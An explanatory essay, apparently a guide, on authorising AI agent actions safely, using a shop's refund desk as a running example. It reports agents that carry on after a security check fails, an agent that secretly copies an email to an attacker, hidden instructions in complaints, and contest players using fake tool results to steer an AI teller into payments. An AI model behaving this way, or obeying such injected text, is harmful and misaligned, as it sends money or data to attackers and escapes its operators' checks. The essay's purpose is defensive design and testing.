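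The case for allowing unverified requests is stronger for urgent services. Suppose the shop that sells gas heaters loses $200 when it sends an emergency team to a false report, and puts the cost of ignoring a real leak at $1 million. With the same reviewer as before, allowing is the cheapest choice until about 99% of the reports are false. Escalation does badly because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses even 2% of genuine leaks adds an average cost of $20,000 per genuine leak. The formula also understates the cost of escalation because it leaves out the harm done while the report waits.

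Failing closed can also destroy work. An agent three hours into reconciling accounts may have to start again if a failed check ends its session, and it may leave the accounts half changed. Suspending the agent partly solves this problem, because Tallam's Escalate keeps the agent's state so it can continue from the same point.

Attackers can cause outages, a possibility usually left out of the argument from availability. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a broker program that, at its higher security levels, rejects requests whenever it can't reach the service that lists withdrawn credentials. Otherwise an attacker could isolate the broker and keep using an old, compromised certificate. An outage may be part of an attack, so it isn't evidence that p has stayed at its usual level.

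The agent also should not decide for itself what to do when a check fails. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) tested how agents recovered by making the first three calls to a protection service fail. Without an added defence, agents running on Qwen Plus lost the protection in 75.0% of cases, those on GPT-4o mini in 57.1%, and those on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 47.2%. They often finished their tasks anyway, so an operator who looked only at completed work would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

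Most systems have options between stopping everything and trusting everyone. The first is to continue with reduced permissions. When the refund desk's identity service goes down, for example, the desk applies the $50 limit to everyone. Tallam's architecture includes an interruption called Narrow, which lets the agent continue with only some of its powers.

The second option is read-only operation, in which the agent looks up orders and drafts decisions but changes nothing. If the main concern is a wrongful payment, the agent can still do much of its work at little risk. Read-only operation is a poor choice when the information is sensitive, because letting a stranger read other customers' addresses is already harmful.

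*AuthGuard-R* adapts reduced permissions to machines that can hurt people. Its robots fail closed for ordinary tasks, but a separate policy authorises a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, moving to a marked safe position or asking for human help. None of these actions advances the robot's mission, so a forger gains little by triggering them. The heater shop could likewise let anyone report a gas leak but require proof to cancel a report.

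Sometimes these measures aren't enough, and the shop has to restore full service before the identity check is working. It can do so through an override that names the person responsible, records the reason, covers only particular actions and expires after an hour. Without an expiry, a temporary exception could become the normal way the desk works. The override also has to authenticate its user without relying on the broken service, for example with a code kept in the manager's safe, or it will be unavailable when the shop needs it.

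### What current products do

Several widely used coding tools fail open by default. Their users can attach hooks, small programs that run at set points and can block an action. The *Hooks* documentation for Cursor, a popular AI code editor, describes a setting called `failClosed` that is off unless the user turns it on. The table compares this default with other documented defaults.

| Product | What goes wrong | Default | Alternative |
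|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor hooks | The hook crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, a structured text format | The action proceeds | Turn on `failClosed` |
| Claude Code hooks, July 2025 | The hook exits with an error code other than 2 | The action proceeds | Exit with code 2 to block |
| DefenseClaw | The gateway sends a bad reply or can't be reached | The action proceeds | Stricter settings for each case |
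| Open Agent Passport | The authorisation service is unavailable | The call is denied | Choose to fail open |

The second row comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Newer versions also let hook authors specify that a failure should block the action. The third row comes from Cisco's *Fail modes*, which exists because DefenseClaw, the company's security software for agents, uses "fail open" and "fail closed" for three separate settings. An operator who makes only one setting strict may believe the system fails closed, even though actions would still go through if the gateway were unreachable.

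These defaults are easier to understand given that Cursor's documentation suggests using hooks to format code and collect usage statistics as well as to control risky operations. A broken formatter shouldn't stop a programmer from working, but a broken security check should stop the command it was meant to examine. Because both kinds of hook share one default, anyone who writes a security hook has to know that the setting exists. Cursor's users also can't yet rely on escalation at every point. A hook that runs before any tool may return "ask" instead of "allow" or "deny", but the editor does not currently enforce that response.

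A small mistake can trigger the permissive default. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reported that a hook had tried to block a command but returned malformed JSON, and Cursor ran the command. The user worked around this by building the hook's output with a tool that formats JSON correctly. If a hook pastes the blocked command into its message without escaping it, a quotation mark in the command can make the JSON invalid, and whoever writes the command may be able to put one there. The response on the forum agreed that failing open "is the wrong default" for security hooks.

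Some programs fail open without documenting it as a choice. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 places in 40 open-source agent systems where a program calls a language model and acts on the reply. It reports 146 cases of fail-open handling across 30 of the systems. AI agents did most of the analysis, and human reviewers checked each step.

An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The program treated an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as permission. Two later safeguards would have blocked the action if the check had reported an error, but the program had already turned the failure into an ordinary "allow". Another system, STORM, asked a model whether a topic was appropriate and rejected the topic only if the reply began with "No",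 so a lower-case "no" counted as approval.

These faults are common, but Weng and colleagues judged only 23 of the 146 to be technically exploitable. Correcting the fail-open handling would have narrowed one possible attack and fully stopped none, because the other attacks depended on different weaknesses. The count measures how often programmers mishandle failure, while the damage depends on what the check was protecting.

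A hook fails open easily because the action can run without anything from the hook. *AuthGuard-R* warns that a robot's controller might likewise carry out the model's raw instruction after the authorisation program crashes, so it requires commands to pass through that program to reach the motors. The credential broker from aiAuthZ protects the refund desk in the same way. If the gateway crashes, it can't supply the payment password, so no refund goes out even if nobody wrote an error handler.

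## How can human review avoid being deceived by the same claim?

Escalation protects the shop only if the reviewer has better evidence than the software had. Suppose the refund desk cannot authenticate a $4,800 request and sends it to Dana, the manager, with the note "reviewer-v3 has checked this order and recommends a refund". The note repeats the same claim the desk could not verify. If Dana believes it, the forger gets the money anyway, and the refund is logged as approved by a manager.

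The reviewer can be the same person who made the request. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos*, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?* that both confirmations came from the requester, who did not own the agent.

### The Arup fraud

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design firm, received an email that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a video call about confidential transactions. Prakash (2024) reports in Fortune's *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* that the officer and the other colleagues on the call were deepfakes, with video and voices fabricated using AI. The employee put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers.

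The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes the case without naming Arup. Police believed that the fraudster had made the video conference in advance from public clips, so the employee never interacted with anyone on it. The fraudster ended the meeting on a pretext and sent the remaining payment instructions by instant message.

The employee had apparently checked a suspicious email against a meeting with people he knew. But the email had led him to the meeting, and the same fraudster controlled both, so the meeting could not confirm that the email was genuine. He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in the UK, which the fraudster did not control. The company began investigating a week after the first contact.

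Prakash suggests asking a person on a video call to turn their head, because a fake image may distort. Hong Kong police give similar advice, but also recommend a phone call to verify any request for money. The phone call is the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on flaws in the fake, which are likely to become rarer. The number must come from a source the requester could not have edited. If Lee gets a message from "Dana" asking him to release a refund, he should call the number in the staff directory, not one in the message. For a customer, the shop can use the phone number stored with the original order, provided nobody has changed it since. The agents Doug and Mira used a separate channel, but they asked a Discord account to vouch for itself when the suspect might have controlled it.

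### What the reviewer should see

Dana cannot call someone about every request, so the review screen has to show her evidence that the requester didn't supply. A card for the $4,800 request might look like this:

| Line on the card | Example | Where the desk gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund $4,800 on order 1182 to the payment card ending 4417 | The stored payment instruction |
| Effect | The money leaves today, and the shop cannot recall it | The payment system's rules |
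| Identity claim | "reviewer-v3", unproven | The request |
| Failed check | No credential came with the request | The gateway's log |
| Facts about the order | The customer paid $4,800 with that card; the warehouse has received no return | Payment and warehouse records |
| Explanation | The customer's complaint, in a box marked "unverified" | The requester |

Dana's next step depends on why the check failed. If the identity service timed out, she can wait ten minutes and let the desk try again. If the request had no credential, waiting won't help, and she needs to contact the customer.

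The action shown to the reviewer has to come from the instruction that the software will carry out. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) apply this rule to AI agents that operate a web browser. A malicious page can label a button "Continue" when pressing it sends money, so their software ignores the label and reads the recipient and amount from the form that the browser is about to submit. It shows these details on a card, along with whether they came from the user's instruction or from the page. The card appears in the browser's own frame, where a web page cannot draw over it or push part of it out of view.

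Reviewers can struggle to judge even the real action if the card shows only a technical command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 31 cases of uninformative approval prompts among 290 reports about agents and users' files. One prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. Dana would then see that the shop can cancel store credit but not a card refund.

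The agent should not write the description that Dana relies on. South recommends a standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which sends an approval request to the person's own device. This stops the agent from answering its own request, but CIBA also lets the agent attach an explanation, which can still mislead Dana about what she is approving.

Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the source of an action's description matters. In one case, a user had asked an agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to an attacker's address. The researchers gave the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, which omitted the extra recipient, but refused when they saw a card that the gateway had built from the actual email command. Across all tests, the card raised the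 share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, although the researchers blame most of those refusals on placeholder text in their test material. The experiment had no human participants, so it supports the card's design but doesn't show how often staff would read it properly.

Some of the shop's own records may also come from the customer, so they need care. A customer may be able to edit the name and address in their account, and a picture of a postal receipt is still the customer's evidence after the shop stores it. A warehouse scan is better evidence because an employee made it when the parcel arrived. A model's summary of the complaint doesn't belong among the facts, since the complaint may have influenced it.

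### An approval for one refund only

Suppose Dana sees an accurate card and approves a $60 refund on order 1190. The desk records that she has approved "refund" in this session. The agent then reads another complaint, follows hidden instructions in it and requests a $4,800 refund on order 2206. The desk finds the earlier "refund" approval and pays. Dana made no mistake, but the desk hadn't recorded which order and amount she approved.

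A sound approval contains the details that the desk left out and works as follows.

1. The gateway writes out the whole action in a standard form, including the order, the amount and the destination card, and computes a hash of it.
2. It builds Dana's card from that record, gives the approval a random number of its own and sets a deadline, such as two hours.
3. Dana proves who she is and signs the hash and the random number with a key that the agent can't reach.
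4. Before paying, the gateway hashes the action that is about to run and compares the result with the hash Dana signed.
5. If the two match and the deadline has not passed, the gateway marks the approval as used and then pays.
6. If Dana hasn't answered by the deadline, the gateway refuses the refund.

The $4,800 request now fails at step 4 because its order and amount produce a different hash. A second request for $60 on order 1190 would produce the same hash as the first, but the rule that an approval works only once stops the agent from collecting the refund twice. Without the standard form in step 1, one program could write "60" and another "60.00", and the gateway would reject a refund that Dana approved.

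Payment law already uses this idea. Kodathala and colleagues cite European rules for remote payments that require the code a payer enters to be tied to the amount and the payee, so changing either makes the code invalid. They audited ten agent runtimes and were able to test eight for a similar link between approval and action. In four of the eight, the action could be changed after a person had approved it.

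In step 3, Dana could sign with a passkey, a secret key that her phone stores and uses only after she unlocks the phone. The phone signs the hash but does not display the refund, so she still depends on the card being accurate. In experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, a second device gave no measurable benefit over a trusted card on the agent's machine. The shop could therefore start with the card and add phones later, though an attacker who took over the agent's machine could change the card.

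AegisAgent, a small open-source authorisation gateway, uses similar rules. Its *ADR-0005* (2026), the project's record of a design decision, requires the software to use up an approval before the action runs. The order matters if the program crashes between the two steps. A gateway that pays a refund first could restart, find the approval unused and pay again. Using up the approval first prevents this double payment, although the gateway might restart without having paid, and Dana would then have to approve the refund again.

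The gateway must also authenticate the reviewer's answer. According to AegisAgent's *Fail-closed behavior guide*, approvals can arrive through Slack, a workplace chat service. Like aiAuthZ, the gateway checks the signature and age of each approval, and it rejects every approval if nobody has set up the secret needed for the check. A valid signature shows only that the answer came through Slack, so the gateway still relies on Slack to identify Dana correctly.

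The two AegisAgent documents describe how the project intends its software to behave, and the tests the guide lists are the project's own. According to the design record, the project accepts that even an approved action will have to wait if the approval service goes down.

### When reviewers approve almost everything

Consent fatigue is the tendency to approve requests by reflex after seeing too many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

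Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work. Once in each session, the company replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes could not damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than an employee spending the shop's money. None of them was judging an identity claim. Still, the result makes the 5% error rate in the refund desk's cost comparison look optimistic. If Dana missed forgeries as often as the testers missed dangerous commands, escalation would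 never be the cheapest choice.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants reviewed every action individually, while others first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for types of action such as spending money. Participants who set rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but the share of excessive actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower.

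Most of their rules were "ask" rules, which sent the decision back to them later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the standing rules, participants had personally approved 133. The groups' screens differed in several ways, so the study doesn't establish why those participants approved more. But it shows that a person can write a cautious rule and then approve an action the rule was meant to catch.

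*Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Dana's last 200 approvals are therefore a poor reason for the shop to start paying similar refunds without asking her.

### Flooding the queue

An attacker can deliberately tire a reviewer by sending hundreds of requests and hiding the valuable one among them. Kodathala and colleagues simulated floods against their own gateway, which limits the number of requests, and the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. The approver was also simulated, so the figures don't predict how often Dana would give in, but they suggest that limits alone may not solve the problem. Of the seven agent runtimes in which the researchers could measure flooding, none limited it within a single run.

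The simplest remedy is to limit how many reviews each authenticated sender can have open. This would contain a faulty or hijacked reviewer-v3, but it would also delay its genuine requests on a busy day. The limit does little against unauthenticated senders, because a forger can use a new name for every request. Counting requests by the claimed name would make matters worse, since a forger could send 100 requests as "reviewer-v3" and use up the real model's allowance. For unauthenticated senders, the shop can rely on the cap of one open review per order and keep their requests in a separate queue. During a flood, honest customers without credentials would then wait longer, but requests from authenticated staff would not.

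Grouping reduces the number of decisions, since the gateway can merge duplicate requests and Dana can approve several related actions together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask for one decision on an agent's whole plan instead of one for each step. Anthropic's figures give this approach some support, since users rejected 39% of its coding agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Users may have examined the plans more closely, or just disagreed with them more often.

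Grouping refunds can hide one bad refund among 20 good ones. The card should list every refund and the total, and the hash should cover the full list so that the agent can't add another later. Listing every action isn't practical in South's example of an advertising agent, which might make hundreds of budget changes in a few seconds. South suggests that people instead set spending limits in advance and review only unusual requests.

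The gateway can also stop sending requests to the reviewer after repeated refusals. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that normally lets the agent look for another approach after a refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and hands the decision to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available. The refund desk could similarly deny further requests on an order after Dana has refused three. This would also lock out an honest customer who keeps sending the wrong document, so the shop needs a phone line or another way for them to reach a person.

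A $4,800 request without a credential should go to Dana however confident a model is that it is genuine. Letting the model decide the cases it is confident about would also shorten the queue, but Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *JevBreak* that text added to the evidence can change the answers of such decision models, and that a confidence threshold does not reliably catch the change.

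## How can adversarial tests show that forged claims are refused?

The refund desk now has rules for missing credentials, bad signatures, replayed messages and reviewers who don't respond. A programmer could implement any of these rules incorrectly, and normal use might never reveal the mistake because honest customers don't send forgeries. The shop therefore has to test the rules by sending forgeries itself.

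A refused request doesn't show that the credential check works if something else could have caused the refusal. Suppose a tester sends a $4,800 request with no credential and a made-up order number. The desk may refuse it because the order doesn't exist, and might have paid if the order number had been real. The tests for mcp-attested, a security program for AI agents, show how to avoid this problem.

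### Admitting a tool server on a signed clearance

In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) traces the program to the practical problem of letting an agent use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. These are MCP servers, so an agent that connects to one normally gets every tool the server announces. If one of those tools deletes mail, an instruction hidden in an email could cause the agent to empty the mailbox.

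mcp-attested runs on the agent's side and decides whether to admit a server at all. To gain admission, the server publishes a clearance, a short signed document that gives its identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle, such as "internal" or "restricted-plus". The operator keeps a list of trusted signers, with each signer's public key and the levels that signer may vouch for. The program can lock this list at start-up so that a hijacked agent can't add a signer later.

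After fetching and reading the clearance, the program runs eight checks in order and stops at the first failure. For each check, the right-hand column gives a change to a valid clearance, or to its circumstances, that should make that check the first to fail.

| Check | Change that tests it |
|---|---|
| Does the document describe an MCP server? | Replace the "mcp-server" label with another |
| Does it have a signature and name its signer? | Remove the signature |
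| Is the signer on the trusted list? | Name an unknown signer |
| Is the signer's key still in date? | Move the key's expiry date into the past |
| May this signer vouch for the level claimed? | Approve the signer only up to "internal" |
| Does the signature match the document? | Alter one byte of the signature |
| Is the level high enough for the task? | Sign a clearance for "internal" when the task needs "restricted-plus" |
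| Does the clearance cover this server's address? | Publish a clearance for a.example on b.example |

The fifth check stops a genuine signer from granting a higher clearance than it is allowed to. Suppose the shop lets a courier company vouch for servers up to "internal", and the courier signs a clearance that gives its own tracking server "restricted-plus". The signature is valid, so the sixth check would pass. The fifth check refuses the clearance because the shop's list, which the courier can't edit, approves the courier's key only up to "internal".

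The courier also cannot change the level on a clearance that a more trusted signer issued for "internal". The signature covers the level, so the altered document fails the sixth check.

For each admitted server, the operator lists the exact names of the tools that the agent may use, and the program refuses any other name, even if the server advertises it. The program repeats the clearance check before each tool call, but a clearance has no expiry date of its own, so an old one can keep passing until its signer's key expires.

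### Changing one thing at a time

Each test of a forged clearance starts with a valid one, signed by the same code that signs real ones. The tester first confirms that the program admits it, then changes one thing and confirms that the program refuses it at the expected check. If the tester changed two things, the first failure would stop the process, and the result would be the same even if the second check were missing.

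The tests also replace the network with a stand-in that counts every call. When the program refuses to run a tool, the count must be zero. Without this check, a program that sent the command and then reported a refusal would pass.

Metere had a language model write 31 disguised tool names to attack the program, using tricks such as adding a second command ("list_labels; delete_everything"), changing capitals, inserting invisible characters and substituting similar-looking letters from other alphabets. The program refused all 31 with no network writes and accepted only the two exact names on its list. It also refused 12 invalid clearances, each at the expected check, and accepted two valid ones.

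The tests exposed a weakness in an earlier version of the program, which did not tie a clearance to the server's address. An attacker could copy a valid clearance from one server and publish it on another. The signer, signature and level would all have been correct, even though the clearance belonged to somebody else. Metere fixed this by enforcing a signed list of the addresses where each clearance is valid, which is the eighth check in the table.

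The repair has a gap because the list of addresses is optional. A clearance without one passes the eighth check from any address, and Metere's proposed standard includes a test that requires programs to accept such a clearance. In those cases, Metere relies on a secure connection and careful control of the trusted signers. A shop using the program would do better to refuse any clearance without the list.

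### What tens of thousands of refusals add

Metere then used a small open model, Llama 3.2, to generate attacks in bulk. The model produced 47,945 disguised tool names, 27,025 of them distinct, and 14,378 distinct forged clearances that were well-formed enough to read. The program refused every one, and none of the tool names caused a network write.

These numbers provide less evidence than their size suggests, because all 27,025 names tested the same comparison. The program accepts a tool name only if it exactly matches one on the list, and the test counted every other name as an attack. The names could reveal a coding mistake, such as a line that removes spaces before comparing names, but a handful of the 9,012 names containing spaces or control characters would have been enough for that.

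The forged clearances had even less chance of success because the model didn't have a signing key. A better model would have written more convincing documents, but their signatures would still have been invalid. Metere reports only the total refused, so many of the forgeries may have failed at an early check, such as the one for an unknown signer. The 12 single-change tests are more informative because each one had to reach a particular check.

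Metere also ran an agent against Google's live Gmail server. The program forwarded a permitted tool call and blocked a forbidden one before it reached the network. A live test can catch faults in the real connection that tests with a stand-in might miss. But Google doesn't publish signed clearances, so mcp-attested relies on a signed extension on the agent's side and skips the clearance check for Google's servers. The live test therefore covered the list of tools but not the signed clearance.

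Metere's company develops mcp-attested, so all of these results come from the developer.

### Enforcing and warning

mcp-attested has two modes, and only one of them refuses a forged clearance outright. In the enforcing mode, a failed check blocks the connection. In the warn-only mode, the program runs the same checks, records a warning and returns a result that is not "OK", but the software that called it may still go ahead. If that software ignores warnings, the forger gets in.

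The warn-only mode exists so that people can install the program without breaking connections that already work. *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan*, the documentation for a similar program called Bernstein, gives the same reason for starting with warnings when an operator upgrades an existing system. Bernstein logs and counts each unsigned MCP server it lets through, and an operator can use that count to find the genuine servers that still need signatures before turning on enforcement.

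The refund desk could also start by only issuing warnings, but a forger would still get paid during that period. Its tests would have to check for a payment as well as a warning, because the same warning could appear either way. The shop should also run the tests with the live desk's settings, because a perfect score in enforcing mode doesn't show that the live desk refuses forged claims if it is in warn-only mode.

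### A contest with a $5,000 prize

Developers tend to test for the attacks they have already thought of. Uchibeke, in *We built a public CTF to stress-test AI agent guardrails ($6,500 prizes)*, admits that the internal tests of his authorisation software always passed: "My test suite mapped the space I imagined." His company therefore invited the public to attack it. (A CTF, or "capture the flag", is a hacking contest.)

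In a contest, players tried to talk an AI bank teller into transferring money. The contest had five levels, each with its own Open Agent Passport. When the model requested a transfer, a separate program compared the request with that level's passport. Uchibeke reported the first results in March 2026.

| | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Passport | Transfers to anyone, with high limits | No permission to transfer money |
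| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Successful transfers | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Uchibeke reports that social engineering succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and never under a restrictive one. Both numbers are accurate, but the comparison is much less informative than it looks.

At Level 1, the passport allowed the transfers that players asked for. The 74.6% measures how often they persuaded the model to request a permitted payment, and in 202 of the 788 attempts it never requested one. At Level 5, the passport allowed no transfers, so a program that refused every request without reading it would also have recorded zero successful attempts. Uchibeke calls that level "unwinnable by design" in *What We Learned from 4,437 AI Guardrail Decisions*.

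The levels also had different instructions for the model, and its temperature setting fell from 0.8 at Level 1 to 0.1 at Level 5. Level 5 carried a $5,000 prize, while Level 1 had none. Players chose which levels to attempt, and those who attempted Level 5 were more persistent. These results therefore can't show how often the model would have given in at Level 5 with a permissive passport.

The contest also didn't test forged credentials. Players had only a chat window, and the contest's own system supplied the passport, so they could tell the model they were the chief executive but couldn't give the checking program a fake passport. The results are therefore evidence about how the model handles false claims, and they leave the signature check largely untested.

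### The same attacks with and without the check

A fairer test would change only whether the check is on. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) did this by replaying 4,371 attacks from the contest against 14 models in a simulated bank. The most useful results come from Levels 2 to 4, where the passports allowed payments to some recipients but not others.

| Levels 2 to 4 | Model alone | With the passport check |
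|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some tests with the check were incomplete. Among 68,970 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the check, forbidden payments occurred in 105 runs without it and none with it.

This zero is stronger evidence than the zero at Level 5 because the check let thousands of permitted payments through. It refused 187 of the 25,640 transfers the models requested, 148 of them because the recipient wasn't on the list. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check didn't succeed by making them more cautious.

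The benefit is also much smaller than it appeared in the original comparison. Without the check, the models paid a forbidden recipient in only 0.18% of runs, and five of the 14 models never did. Most payments went to recipients the passport allowed.

One group of attacks closely resembles the forged approvals at the refund desk. In 103 attempts, players wrote a fake tool result to make it look as though the bank had already verified the recipient. When the models received the players' full series of messages, these attacks produced forbidden payments in 111 of 1,441 runs (7.7%) and worked on seven of the models. With the check, they produced none in 1,234 runs. The checking program looked up the actual recipient on the list without reading the conversation, so the fake result couldn't affect its decision.

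Uchibeke measured success by executed payments. He also asked two other models to judge the transcripts, and one of them missed 35.6% of the forbidden payments confirmed in the records. That figure includes Level 5, where any payment counted as forbidden. The refund desk's tests should likewise count payments instead of asking a model whether an attack seems to have worked.

Every request in the replay came from an attacker, so the experiment can't measure how often the check would refuse an honest customer. At Level 4, the tested program also required an audit code that the published policy doesn't enforce. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and he designed, ran and analysed both the contest and the replay. He discloses this and has published the data for the replay, so other researchers can at least recalculate most of the results.

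### What zero failures proves

Zero successes in 879 attempts don't show that the chance of success is zero. Suppose every attempt has the same small probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest plausible value of p, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If all 879 attempts fail, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at 3/879, or about 0.34%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of 879 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

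When nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns medical researchers not to conclude that the drug never causes it, and says they should ask how thoroughly the trial looked for it. Security testers have to ask the same about their tests. For example, a test that recorded only the model's replies could report no successful attacks even though the system was transferring money.

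The 0.34% limit also depends on two assumptions that are doubtful here, the first being that the attempts are independent. One player may make ten attempts that are variations on the same idea, and the tester learns much less from these than from ten attempts by different people. In the replay, Uchibeke deals with this by counting sessions instead of attempts. The Level 5 attacks came from 210 sessions, so the limit there is 3/210, or 1.43% per session. Levels 2 to 4 had 790 sessions, which gives a limit of 0.38%.

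The second assumption is that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. The contest's players were volunteers who mostly used false claims of authority and direct requests for money. A professional thief might attack the software instead, and would learn from each refusal. Even a 0.34% chance per attempt would make a success likely after enough attempts.

An attacker who finds a method that works will also use it again, and the average success rate is a poor guide to how often those repeat attacks succeed. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a public contest where more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on AI agents succeeded. The average success rate was about 3.3%, but someone who copies a successful attack may do far better. In Uchibeke's replay, attacks from one session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments.

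Some claims, though, can be tested without estimating a rate. The Level 5 passport contained no permissions, and the program denies any action that the passport doesn't permit. If the program follows that rule, every transfer must fail, whether there are 879 attempts or many more. Uchibeke makes the same point when he calls the Level 5 result "structural rather than empirical". The same is true of exact matching, because a name that differs from every name on the list can't match.

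The argument for signatures is slightly weaker. It assumes that nobody can compute a valid signature without the key and that nobody has stolen the key. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe the first assumption, and 14,378 failed guesses by a language model add almost no further evidence. The second assumption depends on how the shop stores its keys, which guessing signatures can't test.

These arguments don't cover faults in the surrounding code. The program mcp-attested accepted clearances copied from other servers even though its signature method was sound. At the refund desk, an error handler might pay after a time-out, or a forgotten tool might reach the payment system without going through the gateway.

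The rule of three is a poor guide to such faults because they don't occur at random. If the desk pays forged requests only when the identity service times out, a thousand sent while the service is working would miss the fault, but one sent with the service switched off would reveal it. A shop with limited time should therefore test many different kinds of failure a few times each before it tests one kind thousands of times.

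### A test table for the refund desk

The tester starts with a genuine $4,800 request from reviewer-v3, with a real order, the original payment card and a valid credential. The desk must pay it. The tester connects the desk to a stand-in payment system that counts payments, and in every test checks the decision, the reason in the log and the payment count.

Each test should use a new order. Otherwise the desk might refuse a request because it has already refunded that order, and a broken credential check would appear to work. The replay test is an exception because it has to send an exact copy of an earlier request. Its order should be worth at least $9,600, so that the per-order refund limit can't block the second $4,800 refund.

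The repaired desk is supposed to ignore the model field, so the tester varies that field both without and with a valid credential. She first removes the credential from the genuine request, and the desk should escalate. She then changes only the name in the field, and the desk must still escalate. If "reviewer-v3" gets a different result than a blank field does, some part of the software is still using the name to make decisions. She repeats these changes with a valid credential, and the desk must pay no matter what the field contains.

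Other tests change the desk's surroundings. The tester moves the desk's clock forward to test an expired credential. The signature stays valid, so only the expiry check can refuse the credential. The code needs a separate status for expired credentials. The tester disconnects the identity service to simulate an outage.

To test what happens when the reviewer stays silent, she lets a request wait until its deadline passes. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, a specification for a similar gateway, marks each approval request as pending, approved or denied. At the refund desk, a pending request must never lead to a payment, and it must change to denied when the deadline passes.

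The shop should rerun the whole table whenever it changes the code or settings. It should also ask someone who didn't write the desk to add more tests, since a programmer who forgot a case in the code will probably forget it in the tests too.

Every request in the table is for $4,800 unless it states another amount. A desk that refused everything would never send a forbidden payment, but it would fail the last five tests.

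| Test | Expected outcome | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| "reviewer-v3" in the model field, no credential | Escalate | 0 |
| Model field absent, no credential | Escalate | 0 |
| Unknown name, "reviewer-v9", no credential | Escalate | 0 |
| Look-alike name, "reviewer-v3" with a Cyrillic "е", no credential | Escalate | 0 |
| "reviewer-v3" in the model field, drafter-v1's valid credential | Treat as drafter-v1, escalate and log the mismatch | 0 |
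| Exact copy of a request that the desk has already paid | Deny as a replay | 0 more |
| reviewer-v3's credential after it has expired | Deny and ask for a renewed credential | 0 |
| reviewer-v3's valid credential, identity service unreachable | Escalate | 0 |
| No credential, and the reviewer doesn't answer by the deadline | Deny and tell the customer how to appeal | 0 |
| Genuine request with reviewer-v3's valid credential | Pay | 1 |
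| The same credential, with the model field absent, unknown or a look-alike | Pay and log any mismatch | 1 for each version |
| reviewer-v3's renewed credential, after the old one expired | Pay | 1 |
| $40 request with no credential | Pay | 1 |
| No credential, and Dana approves the request before the deadline | Pay | 1 |
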